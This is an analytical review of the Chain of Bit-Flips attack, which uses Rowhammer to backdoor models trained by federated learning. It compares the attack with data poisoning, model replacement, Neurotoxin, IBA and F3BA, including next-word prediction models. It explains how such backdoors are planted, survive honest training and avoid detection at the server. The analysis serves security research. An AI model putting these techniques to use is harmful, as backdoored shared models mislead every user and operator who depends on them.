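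*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) describes twenty Google keyboard models, each trained by averaging updates from at least 6,500 phones per round. The rule would need about 7,300 participations to move this one weight. No phone took part more than eight times in training any of the models, and eight flips of ×16 would raise the weight only from 0.064 to 0.065. Google's server also uses momentum, which carries each update into later rounds and can multiply its total effect by about ten. Even that would raise the weight only to about 0.077, assuming a server learning rate of 1.

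Google also adds random noise for privacy. With the settings that Xu and colleagues give for the British English model, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.005 after averaging. A single ×16 flip of the 0.064 weight changes the averaged weight by 0.00015.

### How long the attacker waits

A flip only counts in a round for which the server selects the victim. If the server picks |P| of |C| clients uniformly at random, the victim's chance is |P|/|C| per round, and the average wait for one participation is |C|/|P| rounds. Hence

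expected rounds = participations × |C|/|P|

*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) models the wait for a malicious client in essentially the same way, with a geometric distribution. Other simulations use a fixed wait. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) compares random sampling with a fixed-frequency attack, in which one attacker appears at a regular interval of rounds.

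The formula agrees fairly well with the simulated federation of ten clients, five per round. CoBF needed 19 participations for ResNet-18, 21 for VGG-16 and 24 for the vision transformer. If the attacks began at round 20, as in the paper's first experiment, then by the formula they should have ended around rounds 57, 61 and 67 on average. Vuillod and colleagues report 54, 60 and 64.

With 10,000 clients and 100 selected per round, the victim takes part once every 100 rounds on average, so the 113 participations for a single weight would take about 11,300 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 1,100. That is more than the 500 to 10,000 rounds that *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives as typical for cross-device training.

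A backdoor needs dozens of weights, though. CoBF works on several chains at once, flipping one bit per chain in each participation, up to a maximum of ten in these experiments. Extrapolating the published totals linearly to |P| = 100 gives roughly 3,600 flips for ResNet-18. At ten flips per participation, that takes 360 participations, or 36,000 rounds.

The expected waiting time barely depends on the number of clients per round, |P|. Doubling |P| doubles the flips the attacker needs, but the server also selects the victim twice as often. For the 0.064 weight, the expected time is about 1.1 × |C| rounds for any round size. The full ResNet-18 attack, with its limit of ten flips per participation, takes about 4 × |C| rounds. The formula gives 38 rounds for the federation of ten and 440 for the federation of 100 with ten per round. On this rough estimate, a training run of 10,000 rounds could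 backdoor a federation of up to about 2,500 clients.

Cross-silo federations, which typically have at most 100 clients, are well within that range. If ten hospitals all join every round, the 44 participations that CoBF needed from the victim at |P| = 10 take 44 rounds.

### Drift from the other clients

The estimate assumes every other client's weight is fixed. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* offers some support for this assumption, since the honest clients' changes increasingly cancel out as the shared model converges. This favours attacking late, but the attacker knows the weights best at the start, before fine-tuning has changed them.

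If honest training pulls the weight back towards its old value, the attacker needs more flips, and in a large federation the chain may stall. With 10,000 clients and 100 per round, each flip in the last stage gains 1%, and then about 100 rounds pass before the next. A pull of just 0.01% per round would cancel the gain. In the ten-client federation, each late flip gains 20% and the next chance comes two rounds later on average, so the pull would have to be almost 9% per round. The published simulations, with at most 100 clients, are therefore a weak guide to how the method would cope with thousands. (Drift in the attacker's favour would shorten the chain, but there is no reason to expect it in general.)

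### Guessing the number of clients

Vuillod and colleagues assume that the attacker knows |P|. That is reasonable in a consortium with a fixed membership, but on phones even the operator has no fixed value for it. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* that 6% to 10% of devices dropped out of a round, and that the server typically selected 130% of the target number of devices, then ignored those that reported too late.

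A wrong guess about the number of clients matters because the attacker fixes the order of the bits in advance. Suppose the attacker plans for five clients but the server averages ten, and the memory cells can flip only from 0 to 1. The first three flips take the 0.064 weight to 0.16, 0.208 and 0.270. The attacker then tries to flip the place-value-1 bit, but it is already 1 at 0.270, so nothing happens and the weight ends at about a quarter of its target.

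Overestimating the number of clients is much safer. An attacker who plans for ten clients when there are five ends at 1.13, only 11% above the target, because bits that are already 1 don't flip again. The attack takes eleven participations instead of five or six.

Losing an update can be worse than misjudging the round. If the server discards the victim's first contribution as late, the shared weight stays at 0.064, where the place-value-2 and place-value-1 bits are both 1. Every remaining flip in the five-step chain targets one of those two bits, so the chain fails. An attacker could repeat the early flips in case one is lost, but this would require more participations. CoBF, as published, also lacks the feedback available to the attacker in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, who can test the shared model each round and adjust.

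### Uneven selection

If the server selects the victim twice as often as the average client, the attacker waits half as long, but the number of flips stays the same. Uneven selection is normal on phones. In the system Bonawitz and colleagues describe, devices train only when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and participation varied fourfold over a day. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available devices contributed during 38 days of training a Japanese keyboard model. The server was more likely to choose devices that were available often or when few others were.

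Selection rules can increase the imbalance. *A Robust Federated Learning Framework for Undependable Devices at Scale* (2024) warns that choosing only the most dependable devices makes participation less even than random selection does. An always-on machine would then be a better target than the formula implies. *FLAME* (2022) favours devices on whose data the model currently performs badly, but it stops selecting a device that has used up its energy budget.

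Google has deliberately limited repeat participation. Xu and colleagues describe a timer that kept a phone out for two to six days after it took part, depending on the model, in the models they list. In an English model that Daly and colleagues trained with a six-day timer, no phone could have participated more than eight times in 5,000 rounds. In their newer system, which Google now uses for Gboard, phones upload encrypted training data and servers do the training, so the phone's memory holds no training weights to flip.

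### More or fewer flips per weight

CoBF allows one flip per weight in each participation because two flips in the same weight would need two suitable cells in one page. Even if the attacker could flip any number of the usable bits, the victim's copy of the weight would stay below 2, so one participation could raise the shared weight w by at most (2 − w)/|P|. For the 0.064 weight, that means at least three participations with five clients per round, six with ten and 59 with 100. Unlimited flips would roughly halve the attack time for this weight, but the number of participations would still grow in proportion to |P|.

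Missed flips, however, make the attack take longer. If only half of the attempts work, and the attacker can tell which ones failed and repeat them, the chain takes twice as many participations. The chain for the 0.064 weight also uses three different bits, so the attacker needs a suitable memory cell for each in turn. *ROBBIN* argues that the flips an attacker plans can never perfectly match those a real memory chip allows.

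## Simulation: the Chain of Bit-Flips attack on a federated system

We can calculate how many flips one weight needs if the other clients don't change it, but in a federation every client keeps training. Vuillod and colleagues included this training in their simulation of CoBF. Honest clients train on their own data, the victim continues training after each flip, and the server averages what they return. The researchers changed the planned bits in software and did not hammer any memory.

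Their failed attempt with WBP's unchanged list of flips is a useful control. Some of DeepVenom's triggers fooled a single-machine model about half the time without any flips, so CoBF's success could come partly from its trigger. But in the failed attempt, a trigger from the same method combined with heavily diluted flips did not produce an effective backdoor, so the trigger alone is unlikely to explain the results that follow.

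### The simulated federation

In the default federation, ten clients hold uneven portions of one dataset. Five of them train in each round, and each makes two passes over its own data. Because a client holds about a tenth of the dataset on average, each round processes roughly as many examples as one pass through the whole dataset. A hundred rounds therefore amount to about a hundred passes, which is a long fine-tuning run.

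Vuillod and colleagues fine-tuned both ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on everyday objects (CIFAR-10), satellite images (EuroSat) and traffic signs (GTSRB). They fine-tuned a vision transformer on 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100), flower species (Flowers-102) and pet breeds (Pets-37). They ran each of the nine combinations of model and dataset five times.

The attacker uses WBP's method and 256 ImageNet images to prepare one list of flips for each model, and reuses that list for all three of the model's tasks. This preparation doesn't depend on the federation's task, so success on all three would be good evidence that the attacker doesn't need to know the task.

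The simulation also includes some of Rowhammer's constraints. Besides limiting flips to one per weight and ten in total per participation, it places every planned bit in a different memory page. The planning rule skips any flip that would change a weight by less than a tolerance ε, which was 0.1 for ResNet-18 and VGG-16 and 0.05 for the vision transformer. It therefore skips a flip that multiplies a weight by 16 if the weight is smaller than about 0.0067 when ε is 0.1, or about 0.0033 when ε is 0.05.

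The uneven split of the data matters less here than it would on a server that weights clients by how much data they have. On such a server, a victim with half as much data as each of the other four clients would contribute 0.5/4.5, or 11%, of the average instead of 20%. An attack planned for five equally weighted clients would then be diluted as if there were nine, so the attacker would have to know the victim's share of the data as well as |P|.

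### Success with ten clients

This table gives the size of each attack:

| Model | Intended flips | Total flips | Participations | Average round of the last flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 36 | 165 | 19 | 54 |
| VGG-16 | 39 | 186 | 21 | 60 |
| ViT | 42 | 202 | 24 | 64 |

By round 100, the attack success rate was above 80% for every model on every task, and ResNet-18 reached 94%.

These error rates include mistakes the models would have made without the trigger, but those were few. At round 100, error rates on clean images ranged from 0.8% for the vision transformer on flowers to 12.5% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Even in that worst case, the model classified at least two thirds of the test images correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it.

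On CIFAR-10 and EuroSat, a score in the eighties may mean that the backdoor works almost perfectly. Each dataset has ten classes, so if the score is a plain error rate, sending every image to a single class scores only about 90%. The maximum is higher for tasks with more classes, such as traffic sign recognition with 43.

Vuillod and colleagues report no loss of clean accuracy during the attack. They therefore omitted the accuracy curves and published one value per combination, measured at round 100, with no matching value for an unattacked federation. Readers could spot a large loss from these values, but not a loss of half a point. The claim is plausible because the single-machine experiments, for which both values are available, showed losses of a few tenths of a point at most.

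The attack might work with fewer flips. Cai and colleagues' pruned WBP list for ResNet-18 had only 11 flips, compared with 36 here. If 11 intended flips grew by the same factor of 4.6, the federated attack would take about 50 flips instead of 165. It isn't clear that such a short list would work in a federation, though, because each missed target would matter more.

### More or fewer flips at a time

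At ten flips per participation, 165 flips should take 17 participations, but the attack took 19 because only a few long chains were unfinished near the end, and each chain allows just one flip per participation. For the same reason, an attacker who could flip more bits at once would not gain much. One of Vuillod and colleagues' two example weights takes nine flips, so the attack would need at least nine participations even with no limit on flips per participation.

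An attacker limited to one flip per participation would need 165 participations, or about 330 rounds in this federation. Vuillod and colleagues varied the limit from 1 to 15 flips for ResNet-18 on traffic signs and found that it had little effect on the final success rate.

A slower attack gives fine-tuning more time to change the bits that the attacker plans to flip. With ten flips per participation, 97.6% of the planned flips were still possible when their turn came, so a plan made entirely in advance mostly survived the honest clients' training. With one flip per participation, the figure fell to 84.3%, which suggests that the attack can tolerate about one failed flip in six.

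This tolerance of failed flips may not extend to real memory, where flips fail for other reasons. In the simulation, a planned flip fails because training has already changed the bit. Sometimes the bit changed because the weight drifted up close to its target, so the attacker loses very little. A flip that fails because of the memory chip always leaves the weight short of the value planned for that point in the attack.

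### After the last flip

Averaging dilutes the altered weight only while it exists on one client. Once the shared weight is near the attacker's target, every client downloads the altered value and trains from there. Averaging then preserves the backdoor, and only honest training can remove it. CoBF in effect turns a fault on one client into a fault on the server, which *FRL-FI* found more harmful because it reaches every participant.

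Honest training removed the backdoor slowly, if at all, from the two older classifiers. In ResNet-18, the backdoor's success rate stayed high for more than 1,000 rounds, about 950 of them after the last flip. When ResNet-18 was trained on traffic signs, the rate was still 94% after 500 rounds. In VGG-16, it was still above 60% at round 1,000.

In *FRL-FI*'s simulation of twelve agents learning to cross a small grid, by contrast, the shared model recovered from random bit flips, even those late in training, provided that training continued for long enough. The likely reason is that a harmful random flip causes errors on ordinary data, which training then corrects. WBP selects flips that hardly affect clean images, so training on clean images has little error to correct.

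For the vision transformer, how well the backdoor persisted depended on the task. On pets, it held up well to round 500, with very little variation between runs. On flowers and CIFAR-100 it faded, and after round 300 it faded faster on CIFAR-100. Vuillod and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the altered weights matter little for recognising pets, so fine-tuning leaves them unchanged. The other is that a client trains less per round on pets, taking 23 steps, compared with 38 on flowers and 78 on CIFAR-100.

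The results don't distinguish between these explanations. A client that took part in all 500 rounds would take 11,500 steps on pets. On CIFAR-100, it would reach that number in about 150 rounds, well before the sharp decline. The pets model would need about 1,000 rounds to reach the number of steps at which the CIFAR-100 backdoor began to fade quickly, and it might well lose its backdoor by then too.

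In related work on backdoors made by poisoning training data, Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre (2025, *Watch Out for the Lifespan*) fine-tuned a vision transformer in a simulated federation of 100 clients, five of which the attacker controlled. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 60% for about a quarter as long on CIFAR-10 as on satellite images or traffic signs, so how long a backdoor lasts depends on the task.

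The same study also supports the idea that a backdoor lasts longer when the weights move less. Some of its models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a much smaller set of new ones. The smallest version had 81,400 trainable weights, compared with 85.9 million in the full model, and its weights varied about 50 times less in the later rounds. After a 200-round attack, the backdoor stayed above 60% for more than 1,500 rounds in that version and for 330 in the fully fine-tuned model.

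The backdoor also lasted longer when the attacker poisoned the data for more rounds. After 40 rounds of poisoning, the attack's success rate was 93.5%, and after 100 rounds it was 99.8%. Although these rates are close, the backdoor lasted more than three times as long after 100 rounds of poisoning.

This complicates the comparison between ResNet-18, VGG-16 and the vision transformer under CoBF. The attack finished well before its limit of round 100, but it stops when the planned flips run out, however strong the backdoor is by then. The models may therefore have started the forgetting phase with backdoors of different strengths. Vuillod and colleagues suspect that architecture matters too, and plan to study components such as skip connections (shortcuts that carry values past a layer) and attention blocks.

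### Federations that stop early or train few weights

A backdoor's persistence matters only if the federation trains long enough to implant it, and fine-tuning a pretrained model can be quick. In *Watch Out for the Lifespan*, the fully fine-tuned vision transformer reached 95% accuracy on satellite images in 7 rounds. If an operator stopped there, the attacker could participate at most 7 times. CoBF's plan for the vision transformer needs 24 participations even with only five clients per round, so most of the chains would be unfinished.

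The learning rate in that experiment was twice CoBF's default, so other federations may need more rounds. Still, CoBF looks much more dangerous to systems that train continuously on new data, such as models that predict when machines will need maintenance, than to a group of hospitals that fine-tunes a model once and stops when it is accurate enough.

LoRA would be another obstacle because CoBF targets the pretrained weights. Clients that use LoRA keep those weights frozen and would normally send back only the weights LoRA adds. A flip in a frozen weight could influence the victim's training, but the flipped weight itself would not reach the server.

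The attacker could target the additional weights instead, but standard initialization sets half of the matrices to zero and the others to random values. An attacker cannot learn the random values from the public model, and flipping a low exponent bit of a zero leaves it practically zero. A newer initialization method, PiSSA, computes the initial values from the pretrained weights, so an attacker could predict them. CoBF could probably be adapted to this case, but the flip counts for full fine-tuning would not apply.

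### A federation of 100 clients

Vuillod and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 on traffic signs with 100 clients, and the server selected ten of them per round. The attack took 347 flips over 44 participations. The last few chains slowed it more than before, since at ten flips per participation, 347 flips could in principle fit into 35 participations.

The attack eventually reached a success rate similar to that with ten clients. Only the later part of the curve is meaningful, because the model was too inaccurate at the start.

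This attack is expected to take about 440 rounds, and the published curves end at round 500. The experiment is good evidence that CoBF can implant a backdoor despite stronger dilution, but few rounds remained to test whether the backdoor would last.

It is also a weaker test of drift than 440 rounds might suggest. If the researchers divided the same dataset among ten times as many clients, each client had about a tenth of the data and took about a tenth as many training steps per round. The whole attack would then involve about as much local training as 44 rounds in the smaller federation, where the last flip came at round 54 on average. In a consortium of 100 hospitals, though, each hospital might have as much data as one of the original ten clients. The weights could then move much further between the rounds a hospital takes part in, and more of the planned flips might fail.

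### What flipping bits in software leaves out

In the simulation, only the planned bits flip, but hammering real memory can also flip other vulnerable cells in the same rows. *ROBBIN* warns that a single unintended flip in an exponent or sign bit can change a 32-bit weight by orders of magnitude and catastrophically disrupt the model.

Averaging would do little to contain the worst flips, those of the top exponent bit, because they make a weight so large that even a fifth of it is enormous. The victim's training would probably break down before it sent anything to the server. The attacker would then lose a round of participation, and the failure could alert the owner.

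CoBF is more exposed to this problem than a single-machine attack because it needs many more flips. Suppose, for illustration, that each flip carried a 1% risk of a ruinous collateral flip. An attacker would have a 70% chance of completing 36 flips without one, a 19% chance with 165 flips, and a 3% chance with the 347 flips in the larger federation.

*BridgeHammer* (2026), which attacks finished models, deals with collateral flips by first mapping which cells in the victim's memory flip, then building the backdoor out of the flips that those cells produce together. This approach would be hard to combine with CoBF, which chooses the weights and bits in advance and often needs to flip several bits of the same weight.

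Vuillod and colleagues argue that a federation gives the attacker a practical advantage, because each participation requires only a few flips and the attacker can use the time between participations to arrange for the weights to sit in suitable memory. This is reasonable, but the attacker also has to succeed many more times. For the two models whose timetables Cai and colleagues describe in detail, DeepVenom made its flips at three to ten points in a single training run. CoBF needs 19 to 24 separate training sessions, and the client downloads a new copy of the model before each one.

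All the experiments used image classifiers and an untargeted backdoor. A targeted version would presumably need some knowledge of the federation's task, as DeepVenom does, and its flips would also have to survive averaging. Vuillod and colleagues leave language models to future work, although phone keyboards are among the best-known uses of federated learning.

The CoBF paper describes its attack as the first use of physical fault injection against the integrity of federated learning. This is a little too broad, because *Remote Rowhammer Attack using Adversarial Observations on Federated Learning Clients* (2025) had already proposed using clients to cause bit flips in the server's memory, and *FRL-FI* had simulated accidental flips in 2022. CoBF appears to be the first attempt to backdoor a shared model by flipping bits in one client's weights. The paper links to public code, but no other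 group seems to have published a replication by early December 2026, so the evidence for CoBF comes from one team's simulations.

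## Comparison with data poisoning and manipulated updates

In established backdoor attacks on federated learning, the attacker fully controls a client and corrupts either its training examples (data poisoning) or its weights or update directly (model poisoning). CoBF is model poisoning, but its attacker controls neither the client's data nor its software.

No published study appears to have tested both a bit-flip attack and data poisoning in the same federation. Vuillod and colleagues call their backdoor's persistence in VGG-16 remarkable compared with that of standard data poisoning, but they ran no data-poisoning baseline. So any comparison has to rely on separate experiments with different models, tasks and learning rates.

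### Scaling up a malicious update

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* introduced model replacement. The attacker trains a model X that does the normal task well and also contains the backdoor. If G is the current shared model, the client sends back this instead of X:

G + γ(X − G), with γ = |P|/λ

The server multiplies the exaggerated change by λ/|P|, which leaves exactly X − G. If the other clients' changes roughly cancel out, X becomes the shared model in one round.

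The researchers tried this in two federations, with a scaling factor γ of 100 in both. One trained a small ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ten of 100 clients taking part in each round. The other trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit posts, with 100 of 83,293 clients per round. The image backdoor made the model classify certain cars, such as green cars or cars with racing stripes, as birds. This is a semantic backdoor, meaning the trigger is a natural feature of the scene and nobody has to alter the image.

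With model replacement, one malicious client raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% by participating once, though the accuracy then gradually declined. Data poisoning alone failed to introduce the backdoor in one participation. When the attacker controlled more clients and attacked repeatedly, model replacement with 1% of the clients in the image federation achieved as much as data poisoning with 20%. In word prediction, model replacement needed only 8 of 80,000 clients to reach 50% backdoor accuracy. Data poisoning needed 400 clients to match that according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of all clients, or about 2,000, according to its results.

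The attacker in the data poisoning baseline controlled the training settings as well as the data. In the image task, the poisoning clients made six passes over their examples, while honest clients made two. This is common in research on data poisoning, and it makes the attacker more powerful than one who can only alter data.

### Rare inputs and rarely changed weights

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, showed that poisoned data alone can be enough to plant a backdoor if the attacker picks the right examples. Their edge-case backdoors use inputs that the model would normally classify correctly but that hardly ever occur in honest clients' data, so those clients' training does little to correct the error. For instance, they mislabelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and sevens from a collection of Swedish handwriting as ones.

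In the weakest version of the edge-case attack, the attacker can only replace a client's dataset, and the client then trains normally. In a stronger version, the attacker also changes the training procedure to keep the malicious model within a fixed distance of the shared one. The strongest version adds model replacement. Wang and colleagues report that edge-case attacks worked across image and text tasks when the attacker controlled 0.5% to 1% of the clients.

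They also proved a result that applies however the weights are changed. If a small change to an input can fool a model, then under mild conditions a change to the weights can create a backdoor, and the size of the weight change is at most a constant times the size of the input change. This makes it less surprising that altered weights can create backdoors. But the theorem limits the overall size of the change, not how many weights change, so it doesn't imply that a few dozen bit flips will be enough.

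Early backdoors often disappeared soon after the attacker stopped. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) addresses this by restricting which weights the attacker changes. The attacker finds the small percentage of weights that changed most in the shared model's latest update and leaves them alone. Honest clients will probably keep changing those weights, so a backdoor stored elsewhere is less likely to be overwritten.

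Zhang and colleagues tested this in federations of 1,000 to 8,000 devices, with ten selected per round. The attacker took part with one device in each of at least 40 rounds. In their main experiment, on predicting words in Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% accuracy 11 rounds after the attack ended, while Neurotoxin's took 67 rounds to do so.

CoBF's attacker cannot watch the shared model to find and avoid the busy weights in this way, but WBP's preference for flips that hardly affect clean images may have a similar effect.

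### Triggers fitted to the shared model

In A3FL and IBA, two later attacks from 2023, the malicious clients keep optimising the trigger against the current shared model instead of leaving it fixed. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared both with older attacks under common conditions. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients, and each of these poisoned 20 of every 64 training examples whenever the server selected it. The attack lasted 300 rounds, followed by another 300 of honest training.

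The first two result columns are for CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, ten of them in each round. The last two are for handwritten characters, with 3,550 clients, 30 of them in each round. The success figures are averages over the last 30 rounds of the attack. All the attacks are targeted.

| Attack | Success, CIFAR-10 | Rounds above 50% afterwards | Success, handwriting | Rounds above 50% afterwards |
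|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Patch split among clients | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Edge case | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| IBA | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

IBA was the strongest attack on both tasks, and its backdoor lasted for the whole follow-up period. But some of this success comes from the optimised trigger itself rather than from corrupting the model. On CIFAR-10, the trigger fooled the shared model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning began. This may also explain why the backdoor lasted, since training on clean images wouldn't necessarily weaken the model's response to features it associates with the target class. DeepVenom's trigger-only scores raise the same problem for bit-flip attacks.

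Dao and colleagues also found errors in earlier experiments. A3FL's published code allowed invalid pixel values, and correcting this made the attack much weaker. Neurotoxin's advantage depended on whether the malicious clients shared one dataset. When their data differed, each client avoided different weights, and the combined backdoor was less durable.

*SoK*, a November 2026 review by Lian, Zeng and Wang, corrects another long-standing claim, reported by many researchers, that a backdoor becomes stronger when each malicious client trains on only one piece of the trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang point out that earlier studies compared several attackers, each with a piece, against a single attacker with the whole trigger. In 875 simulated training runs, they varied the number of attackers and the splitting of the trigger separately. Adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage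 points on average, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same opportunity for tuning.

In one of their tests with scaled updates, one attacker who took part four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers who each took part once. The number of malicious contributions therefore seems to matter more than the number of clients they come from, which favours a patient attacker with one victim.

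### F3BA: flipping signs in software

Among the software attacks, F3BA is the most similar to CoBF. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) presents it as a way to get past server defences. Its attacker also edits individual weights, but has full control of the client.

F3BA first looks for weights that the normal task hardly needs. By default, it scores each weight by

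(current value − previous value) × current value

where both values come from the shared model. The score is negative if recent training has moved the weight towards zero. The attacker takes the lowest-scoring 1% of weights in each layer and flips the sign of any whose flip would make the layer respond more strongly to the trigger. The client then trains on a mixture of clean and triggered images, which ties that response to the attacker's class. The attacker also optimises the trigger itself along the way.

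Fang and Chen used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and measured how much each part of the attack contributed when the server used a defence called CRFL. After 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoor training succeeded 84.5% of the time. Sign flips raised this to 85.6%, and the optimised trigger raised it to 98.8%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the three figures were 65.5%, 67.5% and 99.9%. The flips helped more at round 50 on Tiny-ImageNet, raising the success rate from 50.8% to 71.4%.

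By the end, most of the improvement came with the trigger. Fang and Chen did not test an optimised trigger without sign flips, so the flips might matter more when combined with an optimised trigger. They also never used flips alone, because flipped signs make the network react to the trigger but don't determine which class it predicts.

F3BA would be hard to carry out with Rowhammer. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so 1% is about 110,000 candidates, or roughly ten per page of memory. If half of them had the wrong sign, the attacker would need about five flips per page. CoBF allows one flip per page and ten in total per participation.

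Averaging also weakens sign flips. If one of five clients flips the sign of a weight w and the others don't, the server's average is (4w − w)/5 = 0.6w. Another flip in a later round gives 0.36w. Repeated flips by a single client can therefore shrink the shared weight towards zero but never reverse its sign. The same is true of F3BA's four malicious clients out of 20 if they make up a fifth of the average. This may be one reason the sign flips added so little. CoBF avoids the problem because its target is a larger weight with the same sign, so each flip moves the average closer to that target.

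### Attacker budgets side by side

Lian and colleagues recommend describing an attacker's budget by several quantities, including the number of malicious clients, the updates they submit and the weight of those updates in the average. They also count a backdoor as persistent only if it survives after the last malicious update, a test that 12 of the 19 studies they reviewed don't report. This table follows the same approach as far as the published figures allow:

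| Attack | What the attacker controls | Clients attacked or malicious | Participations | Weights altered | Persistence after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-patch poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Data and training | 10 of 100 | About 300 in total | All, through training | Above 50% for 263 rounds |
| Model replacement, CIFAR-10 | Data, training and update | 1 of 100 | 1 | All, with changes scaled up 100-fold | Gradual decline |
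| Neurotoxin, word prediction | Data, training and update | One per attack round | 40 or more | All except those that change most | Above 50% for 67 rounds |
| IBA, CIFAR-10 | Data and training | 10 of 100 | About 300 in total | All, through training | Above 50% for all 299 rounds |
| F3BA | Data, training and update | 4 of 20 | Repeated | Signs of up to 1%, then all through training | No separate figure |
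| CoBF, ResNet-18 | A program on the victim's machine | 1 of 10, and honest | 19 | 36, through bit flips | High for over 1,000 rounds |

CoBF is the only untargeted attack in the table, so its success rates are not comparable with those of the targeted attacks.

The number of bit flips is also not comparable with the number of poisoned examples, so CoBF's 165 flips are not a smaller attack in any useful sense than several thousand poisoned images. An attacker who controls a client can add a thousand bad images with almost no effort, whereas each flip in real memory requires a suitable cell in the right place at the right time.

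All these attacks can be compared by number of participations, and model replacement needs by far the fewest. CoBF looks efficient compared with ordinary data poisoning. In one of Lian and colleagues' experiments, a lone attacker trained on triggered images in a federation of 100 clients, ten per round, and took part about 20 times on average. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this attacker's success rate was 48.7 percentage points lower than that of a group of fourteen, so it could not have exceeded about 51%. CoBF used 44 participations in a federation of the same size and eventually reached a success rate similar to its result with ten clients.

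But that is weak evidence that flipping bits is a more powerful technique. Lian and colleagues' attacker used a fixed pattern of four small bars and wanted the model to predict a specific class, while CoBF's attacker used a trigger optimised for the model and counted any misclassification as a success. IBA's results show how much optimising the trigger can strengthen an attack.

The apparent advantage in persistence is also uncertain because honest clients in CoBF's default federation used a lower learning rate than those in earlier experiments. The rate was 0.001 for CoBF, 0.01 with momentum in Lian and colleagues' experiments, and 0.1 in the image experiments of *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. A higher rate gives honest training more opportunity to erase a backdoor. When Vuillod and colleagues raised their learning rate to 0.01, CoBF became unstable and usually failed. It might well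 fail in the federations where researchers demonstrated the older attacks, so its survival for 1,000 rounds at a lower rate doesn't show that bit flips make more durable backdoors.

A fair test would give both attackers the same victim, rounds of participation and learning rate, and report targeted and untargeted success for each. Researchers could simulate the bit flips, so the test would not need Rowhammer hardware.

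### Traces on the client and at the server

Data poisoning leaves bad examples in the client's dataset unless the attacker removes them. Manipulated updates require altered software, or at least a program that swaps one model for another. CoBF leaves the client's stored data and software unchanged, so an auditor who checked both would find nothing wrong. If the server traced the backdoor to that client, an honest organisation might get the blame.

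A server that can inspect the update can still see the flipped weights. Flipping a weight from 0.064 to 1.024 adds 0.96, and ten such flips in one round produce a combined change with an L2 norm of √10 × 0.96, or about 3.0. CoBF changes at most ten weights per round, whereas model replacement spreads an exaggerated change over the whole model. Secure aggregation, which some federations use, reveals only the sum of the updates and would hide both kinds of change from the server.

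A drop in clean accuracy can also reveal an attack. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* found no such drop from model replacement, but *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024) found one when clients had very different data. In a loan-prediction task, a comparable attack on the whole model reduced accuracy by about 21.3%. The 2024 paper's own method, which changes only weights that training rarely updates and that respond strongly to the trigger, reduced it by about 4.3%. CoBF reportedly causes no loss, which would make it relatively hard to detect this way.

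### Would an attacker have easier options?

A common objection to Rowhammer attacks is that someone who can already run code on a client has simpler ways to do harm. Shi and colleagues provide good evidence for this. Using one malicious client, they attacked four real federated learning platforms and succeeded more than 93% of the time on each. On FATE and PaddleFL, they replaced the client's training code. TensorFlow Federated and PySyft let the server direct the client's training step by step, so there the researchers held back the upload, trained a backdoored model separately and sent that instead. The extra work took less than 30 seconds, within the two minutes that the platforms' servers generally wait by default.

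None of this requires mapping memory cells or predicting which bits will stay the same. It also gives the attacker a chosen wrong answer.

Shi and colleagues' attacker owns the client, while CoBF's attacker only shares a machine with it. *Remote Rowhammer Attack using Adversarial Observations on Federated Learning Clients* notes that Rowhammer research generally assumes some software access to the victim's hardware, but an attacker can run a program on a machine without having permission to change other programs. CoBF requires no administrator rights, no access to the training data and no dishonest participant.

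Whether an attacker needs Rowhammer depends on what separates the malware from the training software. If both run under the same user account, the malware can probably edit the dataset or replace the training script, so Rowhammer would be a waste of effort. If the malware is confined to a different account or virtual machine, it can't reach those files, and flipping bits may be the only way to change the weights.

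The objection is convincing for phones. Almost anyone can join a federation of phones, so an attacker can enrol their own devices and send whatever updates they like. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that installs altered firmware on its employees' phones. A stranger's phone, by contrast, would rarely take part often enough for CoBF.

A dishonest member of a closed consortium, such as a bank or hospital, doesn't need Rowhammer to corrupt the shared model because it already controls its own data and software. Rowhammer would be useful to such a member only if the consortium could verify the training data and software but not protect the memory.

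The consortium is harder for an outsider to attack because strangers cannot simply enrol. An outsider might still be able to poison the data without running any code at a member's site if that member trains on customers' uploads or incoming messages, since edge-case poisoning requires only bad examples. A hospital that trains on scans from its own machines doesn't give outsiders that opportunity, and if it also trains on its own locked server, Rowhammer doesn't help them either.

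The reply is strongest when an honest member of a small, long-running consortium trains on a rented machine shared with other customers. The attacker can then rent space on the same machine, although getting placed there may be difficult. The attacker has no legitimate access to the member's data or training software. The member must also train in main memory, not on a graphics card.

Even there, Rowhammer might offer a more direct route. In 2015, Google security researchers used it to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary program. An attacker with that control over the victim's machine could use any of the simpler methods instead of the long chain of flips. CoBF's remaining advantage would be that it doesn't modify the operating system or the client's files.

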